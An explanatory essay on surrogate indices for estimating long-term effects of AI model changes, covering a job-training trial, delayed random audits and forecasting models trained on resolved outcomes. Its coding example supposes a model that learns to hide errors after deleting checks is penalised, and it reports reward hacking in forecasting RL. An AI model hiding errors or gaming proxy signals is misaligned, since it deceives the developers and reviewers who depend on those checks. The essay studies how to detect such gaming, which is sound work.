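In a randomised test, half the requests are for bug fixes and half are for features. Programmers leave 70 per cent of the old model's fixes and 50 per cent of its features unedited, compared with 80 and 60 per cent for the new model. The index for the old model's fixes is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4 per cent. The same calculation gives 13 per cent for its features. The overall index is therefore 8.7 per cent for the old model, compared with 7.6 per cent for the new one. After one week, the developer can predict that the new model will reduce the defect rate by 1.1 percentage points.

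The prediction relies on two main conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy requires the new model to affect defects only through the early signals, so that among changes with the same *S* and *X*, defects are equally common whichever model wrote the code. Comparability requires the same *S* and *X* to lead to the same rate of defects in the new experiment as they did before. The method also needs a fair comparison between the two groups, which random assignment provides.

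Surrogacy can fail even if the new model has no hidden effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unrecorded factor may influence both the early signals and the later outcome. For instance, skilled programmers may write clearer requests, and so edit the code less, while also preventing defects in other ways. The old data would then exaggerate the effect of reduced editing on defects.

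### A test with nine years of outcomes

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. They had nine years of employment records from a randomised trial in Riverside, but set aside the later records and estimated the index from 13,725 people at three other sites.

Training raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index based on the first 18 months predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect from those 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the benefits later faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls this simpler approach an "autosurrogate".

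The researchers could then test the conditions, because they had the real outcomes. With 18 months of signals, they found no clear violation of surrogacy. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with similar records, but the violation was small enough that the prediction remained close.

Before the later outcomes arrive, the data can't show whether the conditions hold. Without assuming surrogacy, the same 18 months of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The index was precise mainly because the researchers assumed surrogacy, which they could check only once the later outcomes arrived.

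### How exploit migration breaks the conditions

Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without creating any interest in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts sales that never happen. Adding another signal, such as time spent on the website, would reduce the error, but a model trained on both may learn to raise both without increasing sales.

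In the coding example, suppose the developer has penalised a visible exploit, such as deleting checks, and the new model has learned to hide errors instead. Programmers see nothing wrong in the first week, so they leave more of its code unedited. But unedited fixes now fail 5 per cent of the time instead of 2, and unedited features 12 per cent instead of 6. The index predicts that the defect rate will fall from 8.7 to 7.6 per cent, but the true rate rises to 10.6 per cent.

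This breaks surrogacy because two changes with the same early signals now carry different risks depending on which model wrote them. It also breaks comparability because an unedited change in the experiment is no longer as safe as one in the old data.

Comparability can also fail on its own. Suppose the developer later tests a new harness, and both groups use the model that hides errors. The harness raises the share of unedited changes by 10 points but doesn't alter the defect rates within each category, so surrogacy holds. The old index still predicts a reduction of 1.1 points in defects, when the true reduction is 0.65 points.

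These failures are more likely in RL than in an ordinary product test, where people choose a few changes to try. If the reward includes the early signals, training searches a huge number of behaviours for any that improve those signals, including behaviours that never appeared in the old data.

### A delayed random sample

A developer can detect when the index stops predicting defects accurately by selecting changes at random as the model writes them, tracking them for six months and comparing the actual defects with the predictions. As with any independent check, the results have to stay out of training.

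An exploit that hides errors will do most of its damage among unedited changes. In the example, the index predicts defects in 3.7 per cent of these, but the true rate is 8 per cent. Tracking outcomes for about 200 unedited changes would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A sample drawn from all changes would need to be more than three times as large for the same chance.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a check of this kind on revenue. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue customers actually brought in after 18 months. Decisions based directly on short-term revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice.

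If the prediction was wrong, harm accumulates while the developer waits for real outcomes. If the coding model writes 10,000 changes a month, the 1.9-point increase in its defect rate means 1,140 more faulty changes in six months. By then the developer may also have trained later models on the same misleading signals.

An interim check after one month could help. If a quarter of defects normally appeared by then, the developer would need to follow about 800 unedited changes instead of 200 to look for the same difference. Even 800 would be enough only if hidden errors surfaced as quickly as ordinary ones, and they probably surface more slowly.

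Acting on every early prediction may still be better than always waiting. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on experiments at Netflix, concludes that under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests outweighs the reliability gained by measuring long-term effects directly. A developer can also release on the index's prediction and keep following a sample to measure the long-term effects.

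### Training on real outcomes that arrive later

Some researchers have trained language models on later outcomes, mostly in forecasting. A model gives the probability of an event, and its forecast is scored once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. If a model's estimate is 70 per cent, its expected score under that estimate is 0.21 for answering 70 per cent and 0.30 for answering 100 per cent.

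Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and additional generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.215 for the original model. The market's prices were still clearly better, at 0.151.

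Training on true outcomes didn't guarantee good forecasts. One standard RL algorithm rescaled the rewards for each question, which made a disastrous forecast count for little more than a mediocre one. The model became overconfident, and 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent. Removing the rescaling reduced that share to 7.9 per cent, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers had to add penalties for gibberish and missing explanations.

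*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning when RL alone was used to train a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. The researchers then trained the model on examples of complete reasoning before using RL.

In a later study, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 past events, showing it only news published before each forecast. Its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. The researchers work for a company that generates such training data, but they have published the model and dataset for others to check.

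*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to forecast events that haven't happened yet. Each evening the system selects about 500 questions due to resolve the next day. An agent searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the system stores its work. The following evening the system looks up the results, assigns the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. But the system drops any question whose answer isn't available on time, so the models learn only from events that are settled and reported quickly.

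In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent to gather its own evidence, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5 per cent of the cost. If these are Brier scores, where lower is better, always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model.

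All these projects avoided a long wait by using past events or questions that resolve within a day. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoided it by treating the current market price as the correct answer. Like a surrogate index, the price is an estimate of the outcome, so a model trained on it will also learn the market's mistakes.

Forecasting is also easier to learn from than advice or programming. A forecast usually doesn't affect the event, so one result can be used to score any number of forecasts, including ones the model makes years later. Advice changes what the user does, which brings back the selective labels problem. For example, if someone buys one laptop, nobody learns how they would have fared with another. Old records of code have the same gap because they don't cover the code a newly trained model would write.

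### Whether a simulator is only another proxy

Simulation can fill in those missing outcomes, but training on a simulator's predictions may just replace one proxy with another. In the shopping task, the listing contained the right answer. A simulator predicting whether a laptop would last three years would make many more mistakes, some of them systematic.

Hiding the conversation from the simulator only partly solves this. The assistant can't persuade the simulator that a bad laptop is good, but if the simulator already overrates one brand, customers who buy that brand will seem more satisfied, and training will teach the assistant to recommend that brand. The customer's final rating also depends on the conversation, so a charming assistant may still have an advantage.

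The best reply to this objection is that later events can prove a simulator wrong. A developer can record its predictions for a random sample of purchases and compare them with what happens. Suppose the simulator predicts that 5 per cent of each brand's laptops will fail, and this is right for every brand except one, which fails 12 per cent of the time. If that brand makes up a tenth of purchases, the overall failure rate is 5.7 per cent and the simulator looks accurate. If training raises the brand's share to 60 per cent, the overall rate becomes 9.2 per cent. The developer therefore has to check the predictions separately for each kind of recommendation, and do so again after every round of training.

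Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with people, but they had no real purchases to check the simulated outcomes against. A shop could start that check without training an assistant. It could have a simulator predict how last year's purchases turned out, then compare the predictions with returns, repairs and a survey of randomly chosen buyers.
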